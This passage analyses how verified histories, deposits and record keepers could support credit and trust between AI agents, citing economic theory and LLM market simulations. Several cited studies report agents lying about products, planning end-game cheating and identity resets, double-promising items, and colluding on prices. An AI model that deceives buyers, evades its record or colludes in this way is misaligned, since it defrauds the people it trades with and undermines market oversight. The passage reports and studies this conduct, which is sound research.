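A more basic problem for the supplier in the running example is that AgentValve protects a buyer that pays before it knows whether the service is any good. The supplier ships first and waits for payment, so the system as designed wouldn't cover its risk.

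### A controlled experiment on eBay

Imperfect ratings can still influence what strangers will pay. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and Lockwood (2006) worked with an established seller of vintage postcards who had a very good reputation. He sold matched lots, some under his usual name and others under new names with no history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for the lots under his usual name.

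The same person made every sale, so the difference came from the name and its history, not from better postcards or service. A second experiment compared new names with and without one or two negative ratings, and found no effect on what buyers would pay. Perhaps buyers already expected little from a newcomer, or didn't look closely at the ratings.

The experiment, which involved one seller and inexpensive goods, shows that buyers valued a good reputation, but not that they were right to. Still, the higher price that a good reputation brings gives a seller a reason to protect it, which can make the reputation more reliable than the individual ratings behind it.

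That incentive depends on a good reputation being hard to fake. An eBay rating came from the other party to a sale, so faking a reputation required at least some staged sales. On Base, an account can pay about a quarter of a cent to rate an agent it has never dealt with. If a rating there had to come with a verified payment, the supplier would have better grounds to rely on it as eBay's buyers relied on theirs.

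## Uses in agent economies

A record helps the supplier only if it could change the decision on credit. Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders goods for €2,000, payable in thirty days, and the goods cost the supplier €1,700. The supplier earns €300 if the manufacturer pays and loses €1,700 if it never does. If p is the chance that it never pays, the supplier's expected profit is

300(1 − p) − 1,700p = 300 − 2,000p

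so it should agree only if p is below 15%.

Now take 100 unknown customers, of whom 20 will never pay. Serving them all would lose €100 per order on average, so the supplier turns everyone away, including 80 good customers. Then suppose that customers can show a verified payment history. Nine in ten good payers have one, but so do one in ten bad payers, perhaps because they built it up with small orders. (All of these numbers are invented.)

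| | With a history | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers | 72 | 8 |
| Bad payers | 2 | 18 |
| Chance of never being paid | 2.7% | 69% |
| Expected profit per order | €246 | −€1,085 |

The supplier can now serve the 74 customers who have a history and earn €18,200. It could spend up to €246 checking each history before the gain disappeared.

In this example, the history can be useful even if it falls well short of proof. The supplier makes money as long as fewer than about 63% of bad payers can produce a convincing history. But if bad payers can produce one as easily as good payers, the chance of not being paid stays at 20%, as it was without the history. A log written by the customer's own harness may be close to this case.

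An insurer could use a history in much the same way. If the history lowers the estimated chance of a €50,000 claim from 2% to 1%, the expected cost of covering the agent falls from €1,000 to €500. A company hiring an agent for bookkeeping, or an agent delegating part of a job to another, would worry about bad work rather than unpaid invoices. Disputes usually concern one event, so a signed receipt for that event is more useful than a long history.

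### How strangers can sustain trade

Economists have studied how much traders need to know about one another for honesty to be profitable. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a model inspired by medieval merchants who met at fairs and might never meet again. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, two honest traders each earn 1 and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. Traders value the next period's earnings at a fraction δ of today's.

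Even if no two traders ever meet twice, honesty can last when everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, because a cheat's next partner will punish it. This requires the discount factor δ to be at least as large as both β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). For example, if a cheat earns α = 3 and its victim loses β = 2, δ must be at least two thirds. If traders know only their own past dealings, nothing they do can affect how future partners treat them, so everyone always cheats.

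Keeping all traders fully informed would be expensive, but the paper proves that they can manage with much less information. A judge, called the law merchant, keeps a list of unpaid judgments.

1. Before trading, each party pays a fee, Q, to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade honestly if both have asked and neither has one. Otherwise they effectively refuse to trade.
3. A trader whose partner cheats can complain, at a cost of C, but only if it paid for the query beforehand.
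4. The judge works out what happened and awards damages, but can't force the cheat to pay.
5. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judgment goes on the list.

Let F be what it costs a cheat to pay the damages. The system works if

α − 1 ≤ F ≤ (1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ)

and the victim receives at least C. If F were below the left-hand side, traders would cheat and pay the damages. If it were above the right-hand side, which is the value of all future trade, a cheat would rather leave the market than pay. In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns 7, a query costs a third, and δ is 0.9. Both sides then equal 6, so the damages must cost the cheat exactly 6. Half is lost in the transfer, and the victim gets 3, just enough to cover the cost of complaining.

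Checking a partner's past benefits everyone because it deters cheating, but each trader would prefer to leave the checking to others. The fees solve this problem. A trader can't complain unless it has checked, so it has its own reason to check, and its checking also protects the rest of the market.

The history behind the model is disputed. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) says that the Champagne fairs had no private judges and that public institutions, including a dedicated law court, supported trade there. Milgrom and colleagues allowed for a judge who was a local official, and their proof doesn't depend on what happened in Champagne. But if the objection is right, the fairs are poor evidence that a shared record can replace courts in practice.

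### Labels and money

Traders may not need a judge. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation although each member knows only its own experience. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, so one dishonest act eventually leads others to cheat the person who started it. Milgrom and colleagues note that Kandori considered such a system brittle. One mistake can end honest trade for everyone, as with the collective punishment that Friedman and Resnick considered.

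Kandori's other main result is more encouraging. According to a summary by the economics blogger yyasuda (2005), a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label that changes systematically. The label could be as simple as "in good standing", as long as everyone updates and interprets it by the same rules.

Money can partly replace a record of past conduct. A trader who holds a coin has usually given something to someone for it, and the next seller doesn't need to know to whom or when. Narayana Kocherlakota made this idea precise in *Money is Memory* (1996). He defined memory as knowing the full history of everyone with whom a trader has had direct or indirect contact. Money is a primitive form of memory in the sense that memory can sustain any allocation of goods that money can, but the reverse isn't always true.

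If the manufacturer paid in advance, the supplier would have little need for the manufacturer's history. By asking for thirty days' credit, the manufacturer is asking the supplier to rely on that history until payment arrives.

The supplier may not need full memory. *Money versus memory* finds that a record of a trader's own very recent past can be enough for the best possible outcome, without its partners' histories. But this result depends on the record including the trader's opportunities to trade as well as its actions, so the manufacturer's record must include what it owed as well as what it paid.

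| Theory | What traders need to know | What agent systems provide |
|---|---|---|
| Law merchant | Unpaid judgments, under names that traders can't drop | A few early systems for resolving disputes, but names are usually cheap to replace |
| Kandori's first result | Only their own experience | Possible today, but one mistake could end cooperation |
| Kandori's second result | A label that everyone updates by the same rules | Ratings exist, but the ones in ERC-8004's public registry mixed scales and measures |
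| Kocherlakota's memory | Full histories of all direct and indirect contacts | Nothing close to this |
| Money | That the payment is genuine | Widely available |

Agent markets therefore have much better tools for handling money than for recording past conduct. The law merchant's list looks like the most realistic addition, because it records only failures to pay after a ruling. It would still need a trusted judge and an identifier that a cheat couldn't simply replace.

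### Histories in simulated markets

These theories assume that traders calculate their interests correctly. Language models may not, so researchers have tested the models in simulations. The results are mixed on whether agents' histories help.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Each model was told to maximise its own points. The table shows the average share of the possible gains from cooperation that the models achieved.

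| What the models had | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|
| One round and no help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with each partner's last three rounds | 32% |
| The same, plus the histories of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that could play on their behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that moved points between players | 80% |

Seeing a partner's history helped cooperation, but enforceable contracts helped much more. Adding the histories of earlier partners seemed to make cooperation slightly worse, although in theory it should make cooperation easier to sustain. The results varied enough between games that this difference could be noise.

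The models defected in 80% to 100% of cases against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Perhaps they treated cooperative partners as exploitable. If customers' agents respond this way, a supplier with a reputation for patience might attract late payers.

Gossip worked better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where self-interested agents meet at random and one can give up a small benefit to provide the other with a larger one. The recipient can't return the favour later, so giving makes sense only if others hear about it. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the agents' free-form gossip could sustain cooperation when each read the others' messages before deciding. This is encouraging for shared histories, though agents have more reason to lie about one another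 in a market with money at stake.

### When buyers can recognise sellers

Simply letting buyers recognise a seller from their own past dealings has had unpredictable effects. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for expert services, such as car repair, in which the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. Four sellers and four buyers, all running GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Buyers could recognise each seller from one round to the next in some markets, while in others the sellers' labels changed every round.

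| Instructions to sellers | Buyers' total income, sellers anonymous | Buyers' total income, sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | $160 | $55 |
| No stated objective | $103 | $184 |

The buyers could have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. Recognising sellers made buyers much worse off in one case and much better off in the other, although the two cases differed only by a line in the sellers' instructions. Both effects are statistically significant, with 15 markets run for each condition.

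The buyers seem to have made poor use of what they knew. They chose sellers mainly by price and kept going back to ones that had cheated them. Instructing sellers to care about fairness or total income reduced fraud far more than making them recognisable did. A real operator may not want to give its agent such instructions, and buyers would have trouble confirming that it had.

An agent that reads histories for the supplier would need to do better than this. A fixed rule, such as refusing credit when the calculated risk exceeds a set limit, might be safer than asking a model for its impression.

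### Adding a penalty to the record

Several experiments suggest that ratings work better when a bad rating costs money. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. In half of the markets, buyers had only ratings. In the other half, sellers could also put up a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. They lost the deposit if a buyer successfully challenged the claim, which turned the $6 gain from cheating into a $2 loss.

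| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed products sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Buyers' total benefit | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |

Misdescribed sales fell from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Every market had ratings, however, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed. Each condition also had only five runs, and the number of misdescribed products varied widely between them. In later tests with financial pressure and messages between sellers, the ratings-only markets had only 7 to 10 misdescribed sales, and deposits made little difference during a price war.

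The team also questioned sellers in the ratings-only markets about ways to exploit the system. All of them planned to cheat near the end, when they would no longer need their ratings, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. The questions may have suggested some of these plans, but people do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study in which eBay sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

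A platform can also use ratings to penalise sellers when it can't check their claims. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings in competition with rivals. Even with an instruction to be honest, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases. The platform saw only complaints, some of them mistaken, and reduced a seller's reputation r by

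c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the rate of complaints, τ is the rate it forgives, and c sets the overall severity. With the team's suggested values, sellers lose nothing until complaints exceed about 7.5%, which protects honest ones from mistaken complaints. Above that, the same complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero. The reason is that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each complaint is likely to represent more dishonesty.

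The sellers became much more honest when lying reduced their sales, but largely because, after each fall in reputation, the researchers added a note reminding the model to reconsider its behavior. Telling the models the rule in advance didn't produce the same reasoning. A platform could send such a note, but a seller's operator might remove it before the model saw it. An operator that wanted to protect its sales would have reason to keep it.

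Ratings of finished sales can also miss promises that an agent hasn't yet kept. In one test condition of *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. Copies of an agent that share a bank account could similarly borrow from several lenders against the same balance, so a shared record would have to include outstanding debts as well as past payments.

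### A real market among colleagues

Agents have also traded real goods, but on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's staff over its internal Slack, without asking anyone to approve the deals. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and the deals were worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, the goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service.

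Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods in only one. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, and the other two mixed it with a smaller model.

The participants all worked for the same company, so a buyer whose snowboard never arrived could have complained to a colleague or a manager. The experiment is good evidence that agents can agree on a price for everyday goods, but it provides little evidence about trade between strangers, because the agents' owners had other reasons to keep their word.

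Individual agents can earn very little in the open market. Xiong and colleagues found median earnings of 70 cents in x402 payments on Base. That figure covers one payment method on one blockchain, so it doesn't measure the total size of agent commerce, much of which may go through ordinary cards and bank accounts.

### Whether deposits and guarantees are enough

A sceptic could argue that strangers don't need verified histories because they can protect themselves in other ways. The supplier could ask for the manufacturer's legal name and sue if the manufacturer doesn't pay. It could accept only cards, leaving the card issuer to decide whether to lend the money. A third party could hold the payment in escrow until the goods arrive. Or the two could trade on a platform that compensates victims and expels cheats. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found enforced buyer protection can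 leave people better off than ratings alone.

For small purchases, this argument is largely right. No one needs an agent's history when it is buying a €20 cable with a card. Enforcement also did better in the simulations. In CoopEval, contracts achieved 80% of the possible gains, while partners' histories achieved at most 32%. But those contracts were enforced automatically and at no cost, unlike real contracts between companies in different countries.

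A deposit would solve the supplier's problem in the opening example without any history. With 20 bad payers among 100 customers, and a deposit of d that the supplier keeps if the customer doesn't pay, the expected profit per order is

0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × (1,700 − d)

This is positive if d is more than €500, a quarter of the order's price. But a manufacturer with forty such orders outstanding would have €20,000 tied up in deposits, and it asked for credit because it wanted to keep its cash. Escrow is even less help, because the manufacturer has to hand over the full price at the start. Customers with a verified history wouldn't need to pay a deposit.

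Deposits also require someone to decide who is in the right. In Lei and colleagues' simulation, a challenge always revealed a product's true quality. It is nearly as easy to tell whether an invoice was paid, but harder to tell whether an agent researched a market carefully. And a deposit can't cover a loss much larger than itself, such as the damage from a leak of the supplier's customer list.

Some of these substitutes shift the decision about trust from the supplier to another company. A card issuer still has to estimate whether the manufacturer will repay it, and an insurer has to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes. Both can demand records and compare many customers more easily than the supplier can, so they may become the main users of verified histories. The supplier would then benefit from the histories without reading them.

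An agent's history is less useful for credit decisions, which depend mostly on the company's accounts, than for decisions where the loss would come from how the agent does its work. It is particularly useful in those decisions if the agent's operator is hard to sue.

### Good newcomers without a history

Even histories that work well can make newcomers worse off. Suppose only 10 of the 100 customers are bad payers, and everything else in the opening example stays the same. Without histories, the supplier would earn an average of €100 per order, so it would serve everyone. With histories, 81 good payers and one bad one can show a record, leaving nine good and nine bad payers without one. The supplier would lose an average of €700 per order by serving these 18, so it refuses them all.

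The supplier's total profit rises from €10,000 to €22,600, but nine good customers lose credit they used to get. They could offer a deposit instead, but it would have to be more than €1,400 on a €2,000 order, because half of the customers without a history are now bad payers. This adds to the burden that easily replaced names place on newcomers, since it arises even if no cheat ever changes its name.

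*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers unequal starting positions more generally. The paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests giving each person the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent could use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. If sellers accepted this currency, a newcomer could use some of it as a deposit, provided a reliable check stopped operators from claiming several shares. But the paper also says that regulators might make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. That would help victims find a cheat's operator but make it harder for small operators to start.

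A list of unpaid judgments would disadvantage new agents less than a list of past successes, because a new agent with no judgments against it looks the same as an established honest one. However, an agent that cheated and then took a new name would look the same too.

### Pressure to disclose

Once most customers show their histories, a customer who refuses looks suspicious, even if the reason is privacy. Tomašev and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs to address this. An agent could show that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its budget, which a seller might otherwise use to raise the price. It could also make a fresh proof for every deal, so that observers would find it hard to link its activities.

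This works well for proving that a buyer has funds, but it makes cheats harder to punish. If nobody can link a customer's deals, the next supplier can't find out that the customer failed to pay the last one. The judge's list again offers a compromise, because an agent could prove that its operator isn't on the list without revealing its payments. Someone would still have to confirm the operator's identity when issuing the credential.

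### The power of record keepers

Whoever keeps the most complete record could become hard to avoid, because the qualities that make a record useful also favour a single large keeper. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a reputation system may work only if it covers enough traders and trades, and that asking one central keeper is easier than tracking down each trader's former partners.

Their formula gives an idea of how much it could charge. Suppose cheating gains a trader 2, δ is 0.9 and complaints are cheap. The system works as long as

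(1 − Q) × 9 ≥ 2

so the keeper could raise its fee to about 0.78, or 78% of what a trader earns from an honest deal, before the threat of exclusion stopped deterring cheats. A competing keeper would limit the fee, but it would have to persuade traders to consult a thinner record.

A dishonest record keeper could also threaten to damage honest traders' reputations unless they paid. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some of these threats, because a judge with a profitable business has a reputation to protect. This protects traders less if they have no other judge to use.

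Tomašev and colleagues recommend open standards and identifiers that an agent can take from one platform to another. For example, a marketplace would sign a credential for each successful sale, and the seller would keep it as evidence of its track record. An agent's reputation would consist of credentials from many issuers, so the agent could leave a platform without losing its history.

The drawback is selective disclosure, because a seller could leave out complaints about itself. Tomašev and colleagues would let regulators revoke credentials, which could deal with serious offenders. For ordinary late payments, the supplier would still need someone other than the manufacturer to keep the record, and that party would regain some of the power that portable credentials were supposed to remove.

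### Easier collusion

Records that help traders punish cheats could also help sellers keep prices high. Suppose five suppliers each charge €2,000 for goods that cost them €1,700. Any of them could win more orders by charging €1,900, unless the other four matched the cut at once. If signed receipts with prices were public, the other suppliers' agents could notice the lower price within seconds and match it. Suppliers who expected this would have little reason to cut prices, even without an explicit agreement.

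Language models can already learn to collude. Yang and colleagues cite work in which agents that met repeatedly in an auction colluded without an explicit agreement, and Lei and colleagues cite similar results for markets where both buyers and sellers submit bids. Those experiments relied on repeated contact between the same agents, so they don't show how much a shared history would add. The theory suggests that a shared history could also let agents that rarely meet collude.

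Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that would watch the market, flag signs of manipulation and temporarily freeze suspicious transactions, with people reviewing the hardest cases. These overseers would need tamper-proof records of all agents' actions. If competitors could read these records, they would have the information they need to collude, so access would have to be limited.

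Leaving prices out of shared histories may be simpler. A supplier deciding whether to extend credit needs to know whether a manufacturer paid its debts and roughly how large they were, but not what it paid for each bearing. Publishing debts only in broad size bands, some weeks after payment, would give competing suppliers little information they could use.
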